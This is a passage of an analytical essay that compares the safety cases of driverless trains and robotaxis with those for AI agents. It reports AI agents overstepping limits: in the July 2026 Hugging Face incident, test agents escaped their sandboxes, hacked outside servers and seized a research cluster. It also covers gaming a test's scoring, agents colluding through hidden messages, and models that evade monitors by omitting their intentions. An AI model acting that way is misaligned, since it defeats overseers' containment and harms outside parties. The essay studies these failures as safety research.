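Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not be certified under current European railway standards, which accept redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but not against mistakes that a network has learned. They suggest using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows a safety case to include such mistakes. Another possibility is the EU's procedure for "innovative solutions". Delseny and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can submit a design that departs from existing specifications to the European Commission, which may then have new requirements and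 evaluation methods drawn up.

### Should a detector match the driver or a failure rate?

EU law allows a much easier target than 10⁻⁷ an hour. A railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, estimating the risk directly, or comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, as under France's GAME principle. Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a German federal research centre for rail, argue that a human driver can be the system used for comparison, because a camera and an eye do a similar job.

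To make the comparison, a regulator needs to know how well drivers perform. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from two train-simulator studies with a total of 43 qualified drivers. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 cm wide, appeared on or beside the track about 800 m ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The researchers varied the speed from 40 to 160 km/h and recorded each reaction time and the remaining distance.

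These measurements probably overstate how well drivers spot obstacles. The drivers knew that cubes would appear and met as many as eight in about half an hour, whereas a driver in normal service may go months without seeing an obstacle. The track was straight, and the drivers did not have to decide whether to brake. A regulator would most want to know how many cubes the drivers missed altogether, but the published data leave this out.

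SIL 3 is a much stricter target than matching a driver. Under the assumptions of Gleirscher and colleagues, a detector that meets it may miss only about one obstacle in 830,000. Drivers fail to avoid most collisions even in good visibility, although largely because trains can't stop in time, not because nobody saw the obstacle. A detector somewhat better than a driver would make the railway safer but still fall far short of SIL 3.

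It would be hard to justify keeping drivers to uphold a standard they can't meet themselves. But if one driver tends to overlook cyclists, the next may not, whereas identical detectors with that weakness will have it on every train. The fairest test is probably to require detectors to match good drivers for each kind of obstacle in each condition, such as a child at night or a fallen tree in rain, and not just on average.

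### AutoHaul, an unattended railway with level crossings

AutoHaul, the mining company Rio Tinto's iron-ore railway in Western Australia, shows how extensively a railway can be automated without solving this problem. Rio Tinto's *World first autonomous trains deployed* reports that the $940 million programme automated trains on more than 1,700 km of track between 16 mines and four port terminals. The trains are about 2.4 km long and have nobody on board. According to the Greek news article *Το αυστραλιανό τρένο που ξεπερνά τα 2 χιλιόμετρα*, from Gazzetta.gr, up to 53 now run, as little as 18 minutes apart, each carrying about 28,000 tonnes of ore. Staff in Perth, 1,500 km away, set the routes, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

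Signalling keeps the trains apart much as it does on a metro. Railway Gazette describes a system based on ETCS Level 2, the European standard in which trains receive their movement authorities by radio.

The railway differs from a metro mainly at its level crossings, where it meets highways and other public roads. Hitachi Review, published by the system's supplier, reports 42 active crossings. Besides lights and barriers, each has a laser system that detects objects between the barriers. Cameras switch on as a train approaches so that controllers can see the crossing.

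Obstacles at a crossing are much easier to detect with fixed sensors than with a camera on a train. The sensors always cover the same small area from close by, and they can report a stalled truck while the train is still far enough away to stop. They also don't have to identify the object, because anything that stays on the crossing too long is a reason to stop.

Even this task has proved awkward. Hughes (2022), in a presentation on Rio Tinto's crossings, lists challenges including wildlife, vegetation, dust, the sun, maintenance workers, trains on the next track and even the reflective barriers. He also describes a train stopping about 55 m short of a crossing because a truck had stayed on it too long, and the system applying a train's emergency brake when a vehicle drove around the barriers.

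Hughes counts neither case as a true success, because the company had been "fortunate enough not to have needed" the system. He is confident that it will work when needed, but there have been too few real emergencies to establish how often it would fail. He also acknowledges that it can't prevent a collision when a vehicle enters the crossing at the same time as the train.

Away from the crossings, AutoHaul depends heavily on the surrounding country being empty. Sneider says the locomotives have collision detectors and forward cameras, but the cameras she describes are for recording and for monitoring from Perth. According to an undated page from ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator, Rio Tinto had begun studying the feasibility of cameras that would recognise people and animals on the track. Another project would use track-mounted transponders to make trains sound their horns and flash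 their lights before they reached people at work. Both projects suggest that the railway went into service without a reliable way to recognise a person in front of a train. That risk may be tolerable in a region with few people, but it would not be on a suburban line.

#### The collision of May 2024

Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, an AutoHaul train collided with a stationary one about 80 km from Karratha. Creamer Media's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* reports damage to 22 wagons and three locomotives, and no injuries. According to *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia*, the regulator said the stationary train had broken down and the other had been sent to recover it.

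The Mining and Energy Union blames the collision on a procedure called "on-site override". The union says controllers sent the override command to the wrong train, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant’s safety systems ‘catastrophically failed’ says industry*. Rio Tinto had introduced the procedure to prevent a different kind of collision, after an earlier one on its network, at Marandoo.

The company suspended the override during the investigation but said that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe. In Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024), Rio Tinto says that no one was near the collision, while the union says that workers repairing the disabled train had to evacuate after a mayday call. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports that the national accident investigator did not take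 up the case, which left the inquiry to the regulator. There is no detailed public report like the one on Yokohama, so the union's account of the cause remains unconfirmed.

Neither account suggests that the train failed to recognise an unfamiliar obstacle. Like the Kuala Lumpur metro collision, this one happened during recovery from a breakdown, when controllers were using a special procedure.

AutoHaul trains have also derailed several times. Twenty wagons came off the track in September 2022, according to Mining Monthly's *Australian Transport Safety Bureau*, a list of the magazine's reports. *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed* describes a later derailment of about 30 wagons near Dampier, and an empty train derailed at the port there in February 2024. Worn track or a broken wheel can derail a train with or without a driver, so the number of derailments alone is not evidence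 against automation.

Crewed ore trains have accidents too. In March 2024 a train operated by BHP, another mining company, ran at low speed into the back of a stationary train in a yard at Port Hedland. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) found that the driver had been sleeping badly. A fair comparison would need accident rates per train-kilometre for both companies, with yard work counted separately.

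### Main lines and suburban railways in Europe

European main lines have nothing comparable in regular service. Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026), who include engineers from the German rail network operator DB InfraGO, write in *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* that fully automated operation is not yet the state of the art there. The EU's agreed requirements for automatic driving on main lines still stop at GoA2.

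The work of Herrmann and colleagues illustrates how early the development is. A driver who runs over something usually feels or hears it, stops and reports it. An unattended train needs a separate way to detect the impact, since a detector that missed an object before the collision can't be relied on to report it afterwards. The team fitted a freight wagon with 42 sensors and rolled it over wood, steel, roof tiles and animal bones at 5 to 15 km/h. A neural network using vibration measurements distinguished these events from normal running, including the jolts at points, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Simpler methods that looked for readings above a threshold reached 85% and 89%.

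These results are promising, but they come from one empty wagon that ran over 60 objects at little more than walking or cycling speed. A train at 120 km/h vibrates much more, and it crosses so many sets of points that an error rate of one in 250 could mean frequent false alarms.

Copenhagen's S-bane is a more realistic candidate for GoA4. The Danish state railway, DSB, has ordered 226 trains for unattended running on this suburban network and plans to convert it in stages during the 2030s. S-bane trains already use CBTC and have tracks to themselves, so the conversion is closer to extending a metro's conditions to a suburban railway than to running unattended trains on an ordinary main line. However, the network's long open-air lines are harder to close off than a metro tunnel.

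The main commercial reason for automating open railways is capacity. Delseny and colleagues cite the RER E in Paris, where the plan was to raise the frequency from 16 trains an hour to 22 on the extended line. As with metros, however, better signalling and automatic driving can provide much of the added capacity with a driver still in the cab.

### Robotaxis and the evidence from miles driven

Robotaxis, which carry passengers on public roads without a driver, face more obstacles than any train but can stop in a much shorter distance. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 21 m, whereas a metro train needs about 125 m. A robotaxi can therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the range of its sensors, and it can also steer around an obstacle.

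Developers limit the task by restricting the vehicle's operational design domain, for example to certain roads, speeds and weather. A narrow domain can come close to a closed track. Delseny and colleagues describe a 2020 international regulation that limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h and to roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Robotaxis have a much wider domain, typically the mapped streets of certain cities, where operators can suspend service in a storm but can't keep a child from running into the road.

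When a robotaxi encounters something it can't interpret, such as confusing roadworks, it can request help from a remote employee. At Waymo, the largest American operator, this person answers questions or suggests a path while the car continues to drive itself. This works for a stuck car, which can wait for an answer, but is little use in the last second before a crash. There can also be too few staff when many cars need help at once, as happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights and Waymo cars blocked streets while waiting for confirmation.

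A robotaxi's safe state is also less certain than a train's. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Its software had not recognised that she was underneath. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking traffic, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

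No list of hazards could cover everything that happens on a city street, so the main public evidence on the safety of robotaxis is their crash record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. In an earlier study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

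These are large differences, and the insurance study is useful because claims don't depend on Waymo's own description of a crash. But neither study is fully independent, and both data sets end by January 2025, before much of the fleet's growth. The studies also cover only Waymo, so they are not evidence that other robotaxis are equally safe.

The following example, with rounded and partly invented rates for human drivers, shows which claims such a record can support after 50 million miles.

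| Outcome | Rate for human drivers | Expected in 50 million miles | If the robotaxis have far fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 3 per million miles | 150 | With 30, they are clearly safer by this measure |
| Death | 1 per 80 million miles | 0.6 | With none, the result is little better than a coin toss |

Human drivers would also get through 50 million miles without a death about 54% of the time. To be 95% confident that the robotaxis' death rate was lower than human drivers', an analyst would need about 240 million miles without a death. The method works well for injuries because they are frequent. With fewer than 240 million miles, it can support a claim about deaths only if the cars that cause fewer minor crashes also cause fewer fatal ones. That is plausible but not certain, because software might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that human drivers don't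 share.

Analysts also need to know when failures happen. A crash usually leaves a damaged car, an injured person or an insurance claim, and American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Records of human drivers' crashes are less complete because drivers don't report many minor collisions. Researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and their estimate affects the size of the advantage they calculate for robotaxis.

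Finally, conditions must change slowly enough for past miles driven to remain relevant. Ten million miles in dry Phoenix are weak evidence of how safely a vehicle will drive in Denver snow. A major software update raises the same problem, because the new version may have faults the old one lacked. Companies can test the new version on old situations in simulation and introduce it gradually, but they can't simply add its miles to the old version's.

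Railways can't easily use the same approach, because they have far fewer vehicles and minor collisions to count. Even if all 53 AutoHaul trains ran day and night, they would need about 65 years without a dangerous failure to support a claimed rate of 10⁻⁷ such failures an hour.

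## Which conditions of the metro's safety case do AI agents lack?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to fix a fault in its payment software. The agent can change the shop's code, run commands and search the internet. It also has the credentials (passwords and keys) to publish new code and open the database of customer orders.

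This agent can't physically injure anyone, but it could delete orders, expose card details or publish code that charges people twice. The shop would like to know how likely such harm is before leaving the agent unsupervised. A metro's engineers could estimate this kind of risk because they could list the hazards, knew how often their safeguards failed and had reason to think those failures were independent. They could also rely on a stable environment and on being able to stop the train.

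### Levels of autonomy without a guideway

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify agents, sorts the scales of agent autonomy by whether they measure the agent's performance, its role, or its user's role. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write that the field has no standard scale and warn that regulators could end up applying the same rules to very different agents.

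*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale that, like GoA, is based on what people still have to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and feedback while the agent leads |
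| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and resolves problems that block the agent |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can do nothing else except switch the agent off |

If we treat a GoA4 metro's controllers as the user, the metro is closer to level 4 than level 5 on this scale, because an authorised person has to release a train that has stopped for an obstacle. A level 5 agent would therefore get less human help than a driverless train. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. One exception they allow is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world.

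The two scales differ more in their assumptions. GoA divides a fixed list of twelve functions between staff and machines, while an agent's functions change with each request. GoA's definition doesn't mention the track, but the safety standard for GoA3 and GoA4 metros applies only to an exclusive guideway, and a regulator approves a particular line. Feng and colleagues deliberately define an agent's level independently of its environment, and they describe one agent working at all five levels on the same computer with the same tools. The shop therefore can't tell from "Level 4" whether the agent works on a spare laptop or on the live payment system.

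They would state the environment in a separate certificate. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and surroundings, and a change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. Fisher and colleagues' scale for autonomous systems in general includes some of these conditions in the level itself. A system with "high autonomy" performs all its planned functions "under certain circumstances", such as within a certain area, so anyone who claims that level has to specify the circumstances.

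Feng and colleagues also suggest how to measure an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then gives it more and more help until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. But this measures whether the agent needs help to succeed, not whether it is safe without help. With a pass mark of 90%, an agent could qualify for level 5 and still fail one task in ten, and one of those failures could be deleting the shop's orders.

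### Safety cases for AI

AI developers and researchers began adopting safety cases around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have sketched examples, including an argument that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that this work borrows the term from safety engineering but omits much of the method.

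Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that the typical AI safety case starts too late, with developers arguing that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. They want a case that begins before training and continues until the developer retires the model. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design, and a bird-strike test is only one step in their argument.

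Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers have long had the same worry about bad reasoning, and call a case that merely justifies a decision already made "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper case is a way of gathering evidence about risk. That is true of a good case, but a developer that writes and approves its own has an obvious incentive to write one that merely justifies its decision.

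OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. The guidelines cover only this training, not the model's later use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

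*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that involved agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The company's own advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, whereas a metro needs the consent of a regulator outside the company.

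### Can anyone list the agent's hazards?

The shop can start its list from the agent's permissions. If the agent can open the order database, it might delete, change or leak the orders. The shop can leave out the payroll if the agent has no access to it and couldn't gain access some other way. The IEC's method for breaking down an accident also works here. The hazard might be that the agent can erase live orders, the cause might be that one password opens both the live database and a test copy, and the trigger might be a request to clear out the test data.

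A list of permissions shows what an agent could damage but not every way it could do so. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, including getting around security controls. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures and later restored limited use. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

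OpenAI also found that a series of steps can be harmful even when each step looks acceptable. Our agent might copy customer records into a test folder to reproduce the payment fault, and an hour later publish the folder with the repaired code. With 50 possible actions at each step, a ten-step task has about 10¹⁷ possible sequences.

The engineers of Paris Line 14 were able to cover a huge number of combinations with a proof because they could state in one line what made a movement unsafe. The shop can state some conditions that precisely, such as "no customer record leaves this database", but not "the repair does what we wanted and nothing else". Many of the agent's hazards are ways of breaking that last condition.

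Researchers also disagree about which harms to include. Feakins and colleagues cite an influential definition that covers only catastrophes causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which would exclude any harm our shop could suffer. They ask whether giving a system the wrong goal becomes hazardous only when the damage passes such a threshold. Railway engineers avoid this problem by listing each hazard before estimating its severity. AI developers could do the same, although their lists would be much longer.

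### Do the safeguards have known failure rates?

Some safeguards for AI agents have measured failure rates. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo reported that additional training cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but a safeguard that fails once in 100 tries is only useful in combination with others.

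Agents have one advantage over trains, because developers can test them much faster. If an agent completes three million tasks without a harmful action, the 3/T rule gives 95% confidence that its rate of harmful actions is below one in a million tasks. A developer that could run a million test tasks a day would need three days, whereas a metro fleet would need centuries to confirm its strictest targets.

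The harder problem is making the tests resemble real use. A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it, and OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track how often this happens. A program or a person also has to recognise harm in the results. If our agent writes code with a subtle security flaw, the test may record a success.

The same difficulty affects monitors, programs that watch an agent for harmful behaviour. A developer can measure a monitor's recall (the share of harmful actions it catches) only on harmful actions that someone has already found. To test its new monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which its model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. It gave no rate, and even a precise one would have covered only known kinds of misbehaviour.

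Outsiders often can't check such results. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal aimed at a leading AI conference, sets out five types of safety claim, the evidence each requires and what developers usually don't disclose. One type is the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability "under a stated evaluation regime". Such a claim may not hold under different tests.

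Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to be hard to apply to AI, and note that nearly all AI safety cases so far rely on qualitative argument. They doubt that mathematical proof will work for large neural networks. But they think AI needs something like safety integrity levels (SILs), and that developers' own levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, might be an equivalent. However, a SIL limits how often a function may fail dangerously, while the developers' levels mostly set out which safeguards a model needs once it has certain abilities. A model could therefore have every safeguard its level requires without anyone knowing how often those safeguards fail.

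Their proposal to use the ALARP principle has a similar weakness for the worst risks. They observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears infinite, so even a tiny chance of one would dominate any calculation. ALARP is meant to limit how much an operator has to spend, but no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. The principle works for the shop because the shop can put a price on lost orders.

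### Do copies of one model fail independently?

Developers often use one model to check another's work, and the cheapest checker is another copy of the same model. Suppose our agent makes a harmful change in one task in 1,000, and each copy reviewing its work misses 5% of harmful changes in testing. The table shows how often harmful changes reach the live shop if the copies' mistakes are independent, and if every copy misses the same 3% of harmful changes. All the figures are invented.

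| Reviewing copies | Independent mistakes | Same 3% missed by every copy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 20,000 tasks | 1 in 20,000 tasks |
| Two | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Three | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 33,000 |

Tests of a single reviewer would give the same result in both cases. With a shared blind spot, the third copy adds almost nothing, and the shop would believe itself about 240 times safer than it was. Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Copies of one model have less reason to differ, since they learned from the same data and have the same internal numbers. Different instructions may make the copies notice different things, but can't remove a weakness they all share.

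Shared mistakes can also make a single bad day much worse. Suppose 10,000 shops each use a copy of the same AI agent, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of wiping a database on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one shop a day loses its data, and a small repair team can cope. If the same trigger affects every copy, perhaps a misleading page in a popular manual, all 10,000 shops lose their data at once, about every 27 years on average. The average loss is the same in both cases, but no repair team could restore 10,000 shops at once.

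Metro trains also run identical software, so sharing a program doesn't by itself rule out a safety case. Engineers accept shared software on trains because they have proved the critical part correct and use separate methods to detect hardware faults. Nobody has a comparable proof for the model that all the shops share.

OpenAI guards against shared failures by combining different kinds of protection. It describes four layers meant to reduce dependence on any single safeguard, and says its July incident, in which agents broke into another company's systems, showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. An ordinary rule that blocks access to the order database still works when the model misunderstands something, so it is a much better second safeguard than another copy of the model, which could make the same mistake.

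Different kinds of safeguards can fail for the same reason. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and the company says they are less reliable if the model leaves out an intention to cheat. A model that has learned to cheat without writing down its intention would defeat both its safety training and the monitor, so simply multiplying their failure rates wouldn't give the chance that both fail.

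### Does the environment stay as described?

The shop can describe its own code and database, but other people change the websites and software packages that our agent uses, often daily. OpenAI accepts that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. It therefore combines testing with limited, monitored release, much as a railway uses trial running.

A sign beside the track can't change a driverless train's destination, but an AI agent may treat text it reads in its surroundings as an instruction. OpenAI told its long-running model to post a result only on the company's internal chat, but the model instead followed a public project's request to submit results to the project.

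The agent also changes its own environment as it works, by installing packages, creating files and starting other programs. Under the scheme Feng and colleagues propose, a new tool for changing a database could invalidate the agent's certificate. An agent that can install such a tool itself could, in principle, leave the certified conditions halfway through a task.

Long tasks create a similar problem within the model. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, and had to train them specifically to do better. An hour-long test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on the third day of a task, even if nothing outside the model has changed.

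The shop could make the environment more stable by giving the agent a fixed copy of the code, approved versions of every package and no internet access. That would suit a small repair if the copy contained everything the agent needed, but it would be a poor fit for a payment fault caused by yesterday's change at the shop's bank, which the agent could learn about only by looking outside.

### Is it safe to stop halfway?

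Stopping a train protects its passengers in most situations. Stopping our agent is safe only at certain points in its work.

| What the agent is doing | What remains if it stops |
|---|---|
| Reading the code | Nothing has changed |
| Editing a separate copy of the code | An unfinished copy that staff can throw away |
| Moving orders to a new database | Some orders in both places, or in neither |
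| Replacing a stolen password | Some programs have the new password and others the old one, so payments may fail |

Good software design can remove some of these problems. A database can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and staff can restore a backup. But a backup can't recall an email or a payment that has left the company, so the shop may want a person to approve those actions in advance, as at Feng and colleagues' level 4.

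A system also has to stop when someone orders it to. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a research model that had got around its internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

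OpenAI responded with Control Room, which it announced in November. Each research job has an identity number, and the system that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher cancels the job, it stops receiving model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the system refuses every request. Raj reports that OpenAI put the control in the shared system that runs the models because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to hold critical protections.

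This resembles train protection because the job needs continuing permission to run, just as a train needs fresh movement authorities. The 35-second delay exists because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. A metro train can also run briefly on its last authority, but that authority ends at a fixed point on the track. A stored permission limits how long the agent can act but not what it can do, so within 35 seconds it could run a single command that deletes every order.

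Programs the agent has started may also keep running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a research process can continue after it loses access to the model, although it can't get further output from it. If our agent had started a program that was moving orders one at a time, cutting off the model would not necessarily stop the program. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on false alarms.

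A fault in a central brake would also interrupt many tasks at once. Control Room refuses every request when it fails, which is the right choice for research because unfinished experiments can wait. If a similar control failed for agents working for 10,000 shops, it could leave thousands of databases half changed, much as one emergency handle can strand several trains in a tunnel. OpenAI has deployed Control Room only on its research systems and uses other methods to take down models that serve customers.

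### Do robotaxis make a closed environment unnecessary?

Robotaxis have a strong record on injuries even though they drive on open roads, and one could argue that agents should likewise earn trust through their track record. They probably can for ordinary mistakes, which are frequent and usually noticed soon. A software company with many small fixes to make can count how often an agent breaks something, compare that with how often its human programmers do, and give it more permissions if the agent does better.

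A clean record is much weaker evidence about rare and severe harm. If an agent completes N tasks without a disaster, the 3/T rule puts the disaster rate below 3/N with 95% confidence. The shop could therefore still expect up to three disasters over the next N tasks, however large N is. Using more agents produces evidence faster, but it also makes the next disaster come sooner if the rate is near that limit.

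Society tolerates some road deaths, so a regulator can let robotaxis drive while it collects data on their safety and compares them with human drivers. Regulators can't measure how often an AI agent would attack a power grid this way, because nobody would accept even a few such attacks. For harms like that, evidence that the agent is safe has to come before it is used, from a very large number of realistic tests or from limits on what the agent can reach.

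An AI agent's safety record is also harder to interpret than a robotaxi's, for two reasons. A crash leaves a damaged car, but a stolen password may go unnoticed for months, so an agent's clean record may only mean that nobody has found the harm yet. A crash also usually injures a few people at most, so average harm is a useful measure of a robotaxi's risk. That average is less useful for an agent if one failure can spread to every copy, because the harm from a single day can then outweigh years of good results.

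### What if trains are a poor precedent because they choose nothing?

Fisher and colleagues concluded that most driverless trains have almost no autonomy, which is a serious objection to using them as a precedent. A metro train never has to decide what its passengers really want or whether a rule applies. If the objection holds, the metro's record is not evidence that engineers can certify a system that makes such decisions.

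The metro's safety case doesn't depend on good decisions by whatever drives the train, because train protection stops the train in time even if those decisions are bad. The same approach could work for an agent that chooses its own actions. If a shop's database refuses every command to delete orders, a confused or hostile agent can't delete them with those commands any more than a sensible one can.

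That argument needs a condition that ordinary software can enforce, and for many of the harms an agent could do, there is no such condition. The agent's job is to write code, so the shop has to let it, and no access rule can distinguish a good repair from one with a hidden flaw. Unlike a train, which can't hit another train while it stays within its movement authority, an agent can do harm while staying within its permissions.

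The argument also requires that the driver can't interfere with the protection. On a metro, engineers have to rule out accidental interference, such as a fault that overwrites the wrong part of a computer's memory, but the driving software doesn't try to change the speed limit. An AI agent may look for a way around a control that blocks its task, so anyone writing its safety case has to treat it partly as a possible attacker, and the usual railway argument handles attackers badly.

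Choice also makes accidents harder to learn from. Fisher and colleagues point out that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as it did. A car that speeds because it misread a sign has a different fault from one that chose to speed as the best way to avoid a crash. If our agent deletes the orders because it mistook the live database for the test copy, clearer labels and separate passwords may fix the problem. But clearer labels won't help if the agent knew which database it was in and judged that deleting the orders was the quickest way to finish.

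## Can AI agents be confined to a closed environment?

If nobody can certify an agent's choices, its developer can try changing the agent's surroundings instead, as metro builders did. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) calls this "enveloping", a term from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. A dishwasher has its envelope built in, and factories used to build envelopes for industrial robots inside their own walls. Floridi argues that information technology is now enveloping the world outside the factory.

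A dishwasher doesn't need to recognise a plate, because the rack holds it where the water will hit it. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an essay on Floridi's later work, points out that the plates come out as if someone had washed them by hand, though the process is completely different. It likewise attributes AI's success to building surroundings in which a machine can complete a task without intelligence.

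A metro's guideway is an envelope in Floridi's sense, since it makes driving simple enough for a machine with narrow abilities. It also keeps trains and people apart. For AI agents, these two purposes can conflict, because developers mostly restrict agents to limit what they can reach, and this may make the agents' work harder.

### Fences made of software

Developers have four main ways to restrict an agent. They can run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent's actions can affect. They can let it use only the tools and websites on an approved list. They can narrow its permissions, so that its password opens only one database. And they can fix the format of the task, for example by requiring every answer to be one of 12 categories.

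| Restriction | Nearest equivalent on a metro | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The fenced guideway | Rails already hold the train on its route, but a sandbox has to hold the agent by itself |
| Allowed tools and sites | Fixed routes | A route leads to a known place, while an allowed tool may connect to other systems |
| Narrow permissions | Movement authority | A train can't pick up another train's authority, but an agent may come across a more powerful password |
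| Fixed task format | Stopping at the platform doors | The doors can check the train's position, but a form can't check that an answer is right |

An AI agent is easiest to confine when it has no tools and its output must follow a fixed format. For example, a program that assigns each invoice to one of 12 categories can choose the wrong category, and its owner can count these errors, but it cannot delete a database or write to a stranger. Many useful jobs are this narrow. Confinement becomes difficult when the program also has to phone suppliers about missing invoices.

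### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests measured how well its models could attack software. To see what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and relied on sandboxes to contain them. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with agents working on other tasks.

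Neither restriction held. The sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and that service had its own internet connection. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses in the service, then used it to reach the internet and to leave each other messages.

The agents had begun reaching the internet and communicating in May, during training. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not realise what it meant. Security staff blocked a known route and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI's timeline, staff completed the rebuild on 8 July, and the agents found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate the same day.

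From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and passwords. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. According to Fortune (2026), the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

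OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning that its most capable models write out during training and tests with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 took part in the attack, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the technology company noze. METR was not paid for the work, but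 it relied on OpenAI for access.

The agents seem to have been trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Many agents already had the secret answer to their task but believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

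A train that has no movement authority stops and waits, whereas these agents tried something else when a task was blocked. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

Some agents refused to take part, but this did little to protect Hugging Face because hundreds of others continued. Another agent recognised that the attack was outside its instructions and paused, then resumed when a second agent sent it a "GO" with a deadline. The message had no authority behind it, but the agent treated it as permission.

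### Anthropic's open connection

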